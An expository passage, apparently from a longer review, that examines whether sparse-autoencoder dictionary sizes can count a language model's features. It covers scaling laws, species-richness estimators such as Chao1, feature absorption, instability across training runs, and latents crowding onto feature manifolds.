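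The flattening seems to be general, since it also appeared at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, with other types of SAE, and on mathematical text and Python code.

### A different width for every tolerance

We can use the law to calculate how many latents bring the width penalty below a chosen tolerance t. Setting A·D^(−α) equal to t gives

$$D = \left(\frac{0.328}{t}\right)^{1/0.486}$$

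in thousands of latents.

| Remaining width penalty | Latents needed | Compared with the largest dictionary tested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48,000 | within the data |
| 0.01 | 1.3 million | 10 times |
| 0.005 | 5.5 million | 43 times |
| 0.001 | 150 million | 1,200 times |

Only the top row is within the range of the experiment, and the others are extrapolations far beyond it. Tolerances of 0.005 and 0.001 would both look like saturation on most graphs, but the corresponding widths differ by a factor of 27.

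The estimated number of latents depends as much on the definition of saturation as on the tolerance. Under this law, a researcher who stops when doubling the dictionary adds less than 0.005 to the explained variance would stop at about 420,000 latents. Getting within 0.005 of the ceiling would take 5.5 million, because many small gains from later doublings add up.

The extrapolation is also fragile, since a fit with a typical error of 0.0048 can't reliably locate a point 0.005 below the ceiling. At the largest budget, the three doublings of dictionary size added 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017, so the measured gains shrank by about 23% each time, compared with 29% in the fitted law. Continuing the measured pattern would raise the ceiling by about 0.03 and put the width for a tolerance of 0.005 at about 86 million latents instead of 5.5 million. Four dictionary sizes that span only a factor of eight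 are not enough to tell which estimate is right.

The data requirement would be large too. If each latent still needed 1,250 unique activations, 5.5 million latents would need about 7 billion activations, and 150 million would need about 190 billion. Koriagin and colleagues stored each activation of this model in 8 kibibytes, at which size these would take up about 56 terabytes and 1.5 petabytes, respectively.

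The ceiling depends on the number of active latents as well as on the model. The fitted value of 0.760 applies to an infinitely large dictionary with 32 active latents per token (k = 32). Koriagin and colleagues also trained an SAE with 32,000 latents, about 100 of them active at a time, and it explained 0.763 of the variance, more than infinite width would achieve at k = 32 under the fitted law. Some of the variance that a growing dictionary cannot explain at k = 32 must therefore be easy to explain with a larger k.

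### What the dictionary leaves out

If the remaining error consisted of features the dictionary had not yet learned, we could at least say how much was missing. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tests how well a linear map from the activation can predict the error vector, which is the activation minus its reconstruction.

Features missing from the dictionary tend to cause linearly predictable error, while mistakes in how the SAE encodes features tend to cause nonlinear error. For example, suppose an activation (3, 2) contains one feature at strength 3 along the first axis and another at strength 2 along the second. An SAE with a latent only for the first feature has an error of (0, 2). A linear map that erases the first coordinate and keeps the second predicts this error exactly, and does so for every other combination of strengths. If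 the SAE instead has latents for both features but treats any strength below 1 as zero, its error for each feature equals the strength when it is below 1 and is zero otherwise. No linear map can predict this error exactly for all strengths.

Engels and colleagues fitted their maps on 150,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on 97,000 others. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. This share fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active. A simpler map from the activation to the squared length of the error explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length. Large and small dictionaries reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly.

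Shi and colleagues explain that the linear share averages the scores of all the coordinates equally, although some coordinates vary much more than others. The share is therefore not exactly the fraction of the error that a linear map removes, and the abstract's claim that about half of the error is linearly predictable is only a rough guide.

At the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents was similar, and almost all of the improvement came from the linearly predictable error. Engels and colleagues infer that the missing features are in the linear part, since learning more features reduces only that part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) fits this interpretation. It found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left less linearly predictable error than the general ones in Gemma Scope.

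Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each of the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

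For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fit by Engels and colleagues as

$$L(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

According to this fit, a dictionary with 16,384 latents leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and further growth could remove 12.5 percentage points of that. With about a million latents, 22% is unexplained, and further growth could remove only 3.3 points. If the fit's constant term is real, features still missing from the million-latent dictionary account for about 15% of its error.

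Missing features cannot account for all of the linear error. The constant of 0.186 is higher than the level of the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became. Engels and colleagues attribute this remainder to a dense component of the activations, which is always present and cannot be built from a few directions. A linear map may predict this component as easily as it predicts a missing feature.

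Their checks on artificial data also had mixed results. When they added noise to activations built from a real SAE's latents, the method estimated the amount of noise well. It did not work on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, because the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features even when they had added no noise.

But even a perfect separation would give only the variance of the missing features, which doesn't determine how many there are. A feature that is active on a share p of tokens at strength s contributes about ps² to the average squared length of the activation. One feature active on one token in 1,000 therefore contributes as much as 1,000 equally strong features each active on one token in a million. The missing 3.3% could come from a few thousand features or from many millions.

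### Why a flat curve is not a count

The same tolerance gives very different widths for different models. The table below extrapolates each of the three fitted laws beyond the dictionaries used to fit it.

| Model and active latents | Width where doubling adds less than 0.005 | Width within 0.005 of the fitted limit | Source of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, 32 active | 420,000 | 5.5 million | Koriagin and colleagues |
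| Gemma 2 9B, about 60 active | 2.5 million | 420 million | Engels and colleagues |
| GPT-4, 32 active | 1.8 billion | 1.7 quadrillion | Gao and colleagues |

GPT-4 cannot have 1.7 quadrillion separate features. If each took about 51 bits, the minimum for an arbitrary list of that length, storing them at 2 bits per parameter would require about 43 quadrillion parameters. Most of the latents in such a dictionary would have to describe noise, fine variations in a feature's strength, or particular combinations of features. The error curve does not show where latents stop corresponding to features and start describing these other things.

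Error can keep falling even when the true number of features is tiny. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data had only two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better than the best dictionary of two, on a measure that combined reconstruction error with a penalty for latent activity. Gao and colleagues used Gaussian data with no features, and reconstruction error still followed a power law. A researcher could therefore choose an error tolerance and calculate a dictionary width for data that has no features.

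Like a model's loss curve, the error curve can fail to show where the list of features ends. Suppose the layer in Llama has one million features and the most important ones enter the dictionary first. The explained variance could follow the fitted law up to a million latents and then stop rising, 0.011 below the fitted ceiling. If the layer had a billion features, the explained variance would continue along the same curve past a million latents, but the 96 runs would look the same in both cases.

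The scaling law is still useful for planning. For a given layer, number of active latents and acceptable error, a researcher can use it to estimate how many latents and activations are needed, provided the target is close to the range of the experiment.

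## Rare concepts and the length of the tail

A feature that is active on one token in a billion has almost no effect on reconstruction error, so we can't tell from an error curve whether a layer has a thousand such features or a billion. Any total therefore depends on how rare a feature can be and still count. Suppose the most common feature in a domain is active on one token in 10, the second on one in 20, the third on one in 30, and so on. Then 100,000 features occur at least once per million tokens, and 100 million occur at least once per billion. In this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law, frequency is inversely proportional to rank. The common words of a language roughly follow it.

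### Which concepts have a latent

Templeton and colleagues measured how far down such a list their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries reached. They gave the model short prompts that each named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the final token. The model then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the concept was the most important part of an explanation. This standard was fairly strict, since an explanation about mid-20th-century physicists and especially Feynman barely qualified, and one that gave Feynman only as an example of such physicists did not.

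Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To see which concepts were missing from the dictionaries, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They then counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and how frequent a concept had to be to get a latent was similar in all four categories.

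In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This frequency was a little less than once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and a little less than once in 12 million for the largest. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. Extrapolating from this, they expect that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

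Zipf's law would produce this relation. If the i-th most common feature has frequency c/i and a dictionary learns the n most common features, the rarest one it learns has frequency c/n. Templeton and colleagues only speculate about this connection.

A dictionary's reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The cause of the dependence on frequency is also unclear, because the dictionaries' training data closely resembled the model's own. More latents and more data would help if the model formed separate features for some boroughs but the dictionary's training data had too few examples of them. A larger dictionary would not find features that the model never formed.

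The frequencies are also rough estimates. A search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal, and a latent for a country can fire on a passage that describes the country without naming it. All the concepts in the frequency comparison were single words with few other meanings, so the result is weak evidence about features for grammar, style or the steps of a proof.

### Features that never enter the sample

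A dictionary can also lack a rare feature because the feature never appeared in its training activations. The chance of this, given earlier as (1 − p)^U, is approximately e^(−pU). A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 0.67 chance of being absent from a sample of 40 million, since pU is 0.4.

| Feature occurs once in | Chance of absence from 10 million tokens | From 40 million | From 1 billion |
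|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 10 million tokens | 37% | 2% | below 0.01% |
| 100 million tokens | 90% | 67% | below 0.01% |
| 1 billion tokens | 99% | 96% | 37% |

Koriagin and colleagues found that a buffer of 40 million activations was enough for the explained variance of a dictionary with 32,000 latents to level off. A buffer of that size would still lack two-thirds of the features that occur once in 100 million tokens.

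Real samples probably miss even more concepts, because activations from the same text are correlated. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 100 million on average, but always on ten tokens in the same document. A sample of 40 million tokens made up of whole documents then contains 0.04 such documents on average. The chance that the sample misses the concept is 96%, compared with 67% if the tokens were sampled independently.

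The same arithmetic affects the count of live latents. A working latent for something that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never firing on the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents. Some of the latents they classed as dead in the largest dictionary may therefore work but fire rarely, and the count of 12 million live latents depends partly on how many tokens they tested.

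An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature from one occurrence. If it needs a fixed number of examples per feature, as Templeton and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. At 1,000 examples per feature, it would need 100 billion tokens to learn a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens.

More data would also keep turning up new features, just as it turns up new words. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) found that in six very large collections of text, the number of different words grew more slowly than the length of the text but kept growing as a power law throughout. Growth must eventually level off if the list is finite, but *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) notes that real data often shows no sign of this. A plot of distinct features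 against tokens might therefore rise steadily whether or not the number of features is finite.

### Estimating the species nobody has caught

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a place where they have caught only some. Their estimators use the rarest species in the catch. Let n be the number of animals caught, f₁ the number of species caught exactly once, and f₂ the number caught exactly twice.

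The Good–Turing estimate, which comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, gives the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once and n is the number of animals caught. An animal that is the only one of its species in the catch would have been a new species if it had been caught last. There are f₁ such animals, so if every animal was equally likely to come last, the chance that the last one was a new species is f₁/n. The chance for the next animal is almost the same.

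The Chao1 estimator gives a figure for the total number of species, including those nobody has seen:

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

*Spatiotemporal diversity, structure and trophic guilds of insect assemblages* reports a catch of 434 insects from 75 species on a salt flat. About 33 of the species appeared once and 9 appeared twice. The estimated number of unseen species is 33 × 32 / (2 × 10), or 53, which gives a total of 128, with a 95% confidence interval of 96 to 204. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next insect has a 7.6% chance of belonging to a new species. The 75 known species therefore cover about 92% of the insects on the salt flat but only 59% of the estimated species.

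The formula comes from an inequality. Suppose the expected number of captures of species i is λᵢ. The chance of catching it never, once or twice is then e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) or λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, gives

$$\left(\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}\right)^2 \le \left(\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\right)\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}\right)$$

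The sum on the left is the expected value of f₁, and the sums on the right are the expected number of unseen species and twice the expected value of f₂. The number of unseen species is therefore at least about f₁²/(2f₂). The version used for the insects has a small correction for samples in which f₂ is low. Common species hardly affect the result, because they are almost never caught only once or twice. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that nearly all the information about unseen species comes from the rare species in a sample.

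Chao1 can work very well. Suppose a model has 10,000 features that each occur on one token in 10,000, and a million that each occur on one token in 100 million. A sample of a million tokens would contain all the common features, about 9,900 rare ones seen once, and about 50 seen twice. Chao1 would estimate a total of about 1.01 million features, which is correct, although the sample contained fewer than 20,000 of them.

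If the model also had a billion features that each occurred on one token in 100 trillion, the same sample would contain about ten of them. The estimate would rise by about 2,000, but the true total would be about a thousand times as large as before. No estimator could avoid this error without assuming something about the frequencies of features too rare to appear in the sample.

Chao1 gives a minimum, so it can't establish which of two domains has more features. Even if the minimums were 2 million for prose and 1 million for code, code could have ten times as many features as prose. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) stress in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* that accurate totals are hardest to get from small samples of populations with many rare species, which is the situation when counting a language model's features.

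Researchers have more success with the narrower question of how many new items a further sample would contain. Shakespeare's vocabulary is a classic example. Efron and Thisted estimated in 1976 that Shakespeare knew 66,534 words, including those that never appear in his works. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) predicted the number of new words in further text more accurately than older methods did, but its estimator needed the total vocabulary size as an input, and the paper used Efron and Thisted's estimate.

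### Could researchers count latents in this way?

No published study appears to have used Good–Turing or Chao1 to estimate how many features a model has, or how many latents an SAE would need to cover them.

Unlike an insect, which belongs to one species, a token can have many features. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) showed that f₁/n still works in this case. It then estimates the number of new features on the next token, so it can be larger than 1. In the example with a million rare features, f₁/n is 9,900 divided by a million, or about one new feature every 100 tokens.

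Ayed and colleagues suggest that geneticists could stop sequencing genomes once this estimate falls below a chosen threshold. An interpretability researcher could use a similar rule, such as stopping when new features appear less than once in 10,000 tokens, without estimating the total number of features. However, the method assumes independent samples, and its guarantee weakens as the number of features per observation grows. For a million tokens with 100 features each, the guarantee only limits the typical error to 0.014 new features per token. A million unseen features that each occur once in 100 million tokens would add only 0.01, so the guarantee alone could not rule them out.

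A harder obstacle is that a dictionary can only detect features it has latents for. A feature that was too rare in the training data has no latent, and a larger test sample won't reveal it. Applying Chao1 to the latents that fire on a test sample would estimate how many of the dictionary's latents can fire, a number that can't exceed the dictionary size.

Microbiologists have a related problem because some programs for processing DNA sequences discard any sequence that appears only once, as it may be an error. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, warn that Chao1 then gives meaningless results, since it depends on f₁. SAE training has a similar effect when it leaves out the rarest features. Interference can instead raise the estimate. If it makes a latent fire on one token where its feature is absent, that latent adds a false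 single sighting to f₁.

Researchers could instead compare several SAEs trained from different random starts. Each SAE would be like a separate trapping session, and the overlap between their latents would indicate how many features all of them had missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that is right, every further SAE would add at least a fixed number of new latents, and the estimated total would grow without limit.

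A trapper usually misses a species because it is rare. Many of the unmatched latents, however, fired more often than the latents that all nine SAEs shared, so rarity can't explain why the other SAEs lacked them. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same latent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) treats two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7, which allows them to be up to about 45° apart. A stricter threshold would produce fewer matches and a higher estimate.

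Language-model researchers have used the estimators for other purposes. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied Chao1 to short prompt fragments that improve a model's performance on a task. They collected fragments in three ways, including web searches and suggestions from a language model, then estimated how many remained from the number found once and the number found twice. They caution that the result covers only fragments their sampling methods could eventually have found. Any estimate based on SAEs would have the same limitation.

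*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing approach to estimate how much knowledge a model has but has not yet expressed, such as mathematical theorems. It extrapolated from about 100,000 observations to a sample 100 times as large. The estimate never falls as the extrapolation gets longer, so here too the total depends on where the researcher stops.

### Firing frequencies in Gemma Scope

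Another approach is to measure how quickly frequency falls with rank and extend the curve. In their paper on SAE scaling, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of several Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, the slope between the 100th and the 10,000th latent was −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. The 10,000th latent therefore fired about 1/30 as often as the 100th in the smaller SAE and about 1/14 as often in the larger one.

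Michaud and colleagues interpret these slopes as values of α between about 0.5 and 0.7. But their formula makes the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so the slope should equal −(1+α). That would make α about −0.26 for the smaller dictionary and −0.43 for the larger one. The published values appear to be a mistake, and the difference greatly affects the estimated number of rare features.

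If frequency is proportional to i^(−s), lowering the cut-off by a factor of 10 multiplies the number of features above it by 10^(1/s).

| Frequency proportional to | Basis | Features with a cut-off 10 times lower | With a cut-off 1,000 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| i^(−1.74) | 16,000 latents, slope read as −α | 3.8 times as many | 53 times |
| i^(−1.57) | 32,000 latents, slope read as −α | 4.3 times | 81 times |
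| i^(−1) | Zipf's law | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| i^(−0.74) | 16,000 latents, slope as measured | 22 times | 11,000 times |
| i^(−0.57) | 32,000 latents, slope as measured | 57 times | 180,000 times |

With the published values of α, the features beyond the first million would account for less than 0.03% of all feature activity, even if the list of features never ended. A researcher could reasonably ignore them for most purposes, though not when looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

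The measured slopes cannot hold indefinitely. The frequencies of all features add up to the average number active on a token, and with a slope of −0.74 or −0.57 this sum grows without limit as features are added. (The derivation that links feature frequencies to a power law in the loss also fails, because it requires a positive α.) If the 10,000 most common features account for 50 active features per token, extending the list to 100 million at the same slope would raise that number to about 600 in the smaller dictionary and 2,700 in the larger one. By the compressed-sensing formula, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could carry fewer than 250, so either the list ends well before 100 million features or the frequencies start to fall faster.

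The coverage test on Claude 3 Sonnet suggests a slope between the two readings. If the model's dictionaries learned concepts in order of frequency, the close match between the three rescaled curves implies a slope near −1. The test uses the frequency of names in text, so it doesn't depend on how often latents fire.

Firing frequencies would reveal the frequencies of features only if latents and features matched one to one. Michaud and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this, including feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire where a more specific one fires instead, and latents that represent combinations of features. Several latents may also split a single feature that varies continuously. If a feature active on 1% of tokens is split among ten latents that each fire on 0.1%, one high point on the curve becomes ten lower ones, and the slope gets flatter although the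 model is the same.

Even an accurate slope for ranks 100 to 10,000 might not apply to the millionth feature. Word frequencies follow one power law for the core vocabulary and another for rare words, and *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* confirms this in all six of its collections. The rare words include technical terms and new words, but also typing errors and variants of common words. The rarest latents in a large dictionary may be a similar mixture.

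## New features or finer pieces of old ones

The extra latents in a larger dictionary may be new features or finer pieces of old ones. To find out which, researchers have compared dictionaries of different sizes and dictionaries of the same size from different training runs. They disagree about the answer, and some doubt that a layer has a definite list of features.

### Splitting and composition

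Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This feature splitting raises the count from one to three, although the model hasn't changed. The higher count could still be correct, because the model may treat the three cases differently.

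Larger dictionaries can also combine features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one latent then needs to be active, so training for sparsity favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information. With 20 colours and 50 shapes, the network would have 70 features, but the dictionary could use 1,000 latents.

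### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that feature absorption, in which a general latent does not fire where a more specific one does, arises when features form a hierarchy. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "starts with S" and "short", and both features are active at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs a total strength of 2 to rebuild this activation. If the latent for "short" points midway between the two directions, it can rebuild the activation alone at a strength of 1.41. A penalty on activity therefore favours the merged latent, and the "starts with S" latent does not fire on this word.

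Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features, one of which occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the rare feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction. The common feature's latent then fired only on the 20% of inputs where the common feature occurred without that rare one.

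They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only slightly with the model's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the general latent's did. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short", but not when the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction.

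Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent has a dominant effect.

Absorption doesn't necessarily change the number of latents, but it makes general features look rarer than they are, so a researcher who finds a latent for a concept can't assume that it fires wherever the concept occurs.

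### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). A count of features would be well defined if SAEs found such a set. To test for completeness, they trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, then copied latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A copied latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information the SAE already had.

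Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they sorted latents by similarity. They classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. In their second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with the smallest SAE. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The other 879 resembled latents in the smaller SAE. Most of the growth from 768 to 1,536 latents therefore added information, but these are very small dictionaries.

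To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's units, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

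A researcher could report 49,152 features from the original dictionary or 2,304 from the meta-SAE, a 21-fold difference. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The unit for words starting with E also looks like the result of absorption. If it is, the model may have a separate Einstein feature that the SAE has merged with others. The experiment shows that latents share components, but it is weaker evidence that the model itself represents Einstein as a combination of a few parts.

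Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models, and none of their dictionaries had millions of latents.

### Different runs, different latents

If SAEs found a fixed list of features, two training runs on the same activations should produce the same latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

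Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, then matched the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

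Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description accurately predicted when it fired, although the other SAE had no similar latent. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a universal list of features.

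In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the 42% in Pythia, but the studies differed in model, kind of layer and dictionary size, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

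The number of stable latents depended on the type of SAE. The table converts the published shares into numbers of latents. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 13,300 | 50 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 10,200 | 560 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 10,100 | 870 |
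| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 8,600 | 1,600 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 8,200 | 1,900 |

All five rows describe the same layer with the same dictionary size. The SAE with the most stable latents also explained the least variance, so a researcher could raise the count by choosing an SAE that reconstructs less.

Unstable latents had little effect on the model. Removing them hurt explained variance and predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. More training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8% with 10 billion tokens.

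Individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but in every run the unstable latents lay in much the same region of the layer's space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAE finds this region reliably but divides it up differently each time. In an artificial test, they generated activations from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a typical latent for the plane had a match in only a quarter of runs. The test shows that SAEs can behave this way, but the region in GPT-2 has many more dimensions than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable directions take up about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones.

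They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Written descriptions still predicted well when many of the latents would fire, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Recurrence between runs therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, unlike a plausible description of a latent.

### When latents crowd onto one feature

In their paper on SAE scaling, Michaud and colleagues explain how a dictionary could have far more latents than it has found features. They treat training as the problem of dividing N latents between features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the layer's space, which leaves out absorption and superposition. The total loss is then

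$$L = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ is the average loss when it occurs.

If every feature is either absent or present at one fixed strength, a single latent represents it completely and any additional latents would be wasted. The best allocation gives one latent to each of the N most common features, so the number of features found, D, equals the number of latents.

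Feature manifolds can use many more latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the latents divided the circle into overlapping arcs, which got shorter as the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 24 latents. The loss kept falling slightly up to dozens of latents, although the data contained only one feature.

To work out the effect on a large dictionary, they suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β) and that the frequency of the i-th feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). This is the problem that Brill solved for networks dividing their capacity between clusters of data. At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the loss equally wherever it goes, so

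$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}, \qquad n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If β is larger than α, additional latents on a common feature quickly lose their value. Rare features then receive latents too, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N.

If β is smaller than α, the loss on each feature falls more slowly than the features' frequencies do. The most common features then take a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The rarest feature found is the one whose allocation has shrunk to a single latent, so N·i^(−γ) is a constant there, and

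$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7. Ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features, and the most common feature alone would take about a third of the latents.

A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million on the manifold. The allocation rule reproduces this result if β is 0.05, because the 97-millionth latent on the manifold then reduces the loss about as much as the first latent for the three-millionth feature. By the same calculation, a dictionary of 10,000 latents would find about 3,500 features, and one of a million would find about 108,000. The ratio of features to latents therefore falls from 35% to 11%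 to 3% as the dictionary grows.

Whether this happens in real models depends on the shape of their manifolds. On the surfaces of artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Each axis had one latent for its positive direction and one for its negative, so a circle needed only four.

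Thresholds may explain the difference. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires for points within 26° of its direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and not at all at radius 0.5. The arc it covers therefore changes with the strength of the feature.

Features in language models seem to vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds are harmless. They still leave the question open because they do not know the frequencies of real features or the shapes of real manifolds. They consider values of α from 0.07 to 0.7, although the higher values are based on latent frequencies that may not reflect those of real features. All these values exceed 0.05, so in their model the outcome depends on whether real manifolds are more like thin surfaces or thick shells.

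They also looked for signs of crowding in real SAEs. If 24 latents divide a circle evenly, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Gemma Scope SAEs, few latents had a neighbour this close, and in one dictionary they checked, the neighbour was always dead. This is evidence against large numbers of latents crowding onto circles, but weaker evidence against crowding on higher-dimensional manifolds, where thousands of latents could spread out without coming so close together.

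Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined known manifolds in Llama-3.1 8B, including years, days of the week and colours. If SAEs used the economical solution, they could reconstruct a manifold with about as many latents as the space around it has dimensions. In all five types of SAE they tested, adding latents well past that number kept improving the reconstruction. For years, some latents responded to the final digit, so they fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

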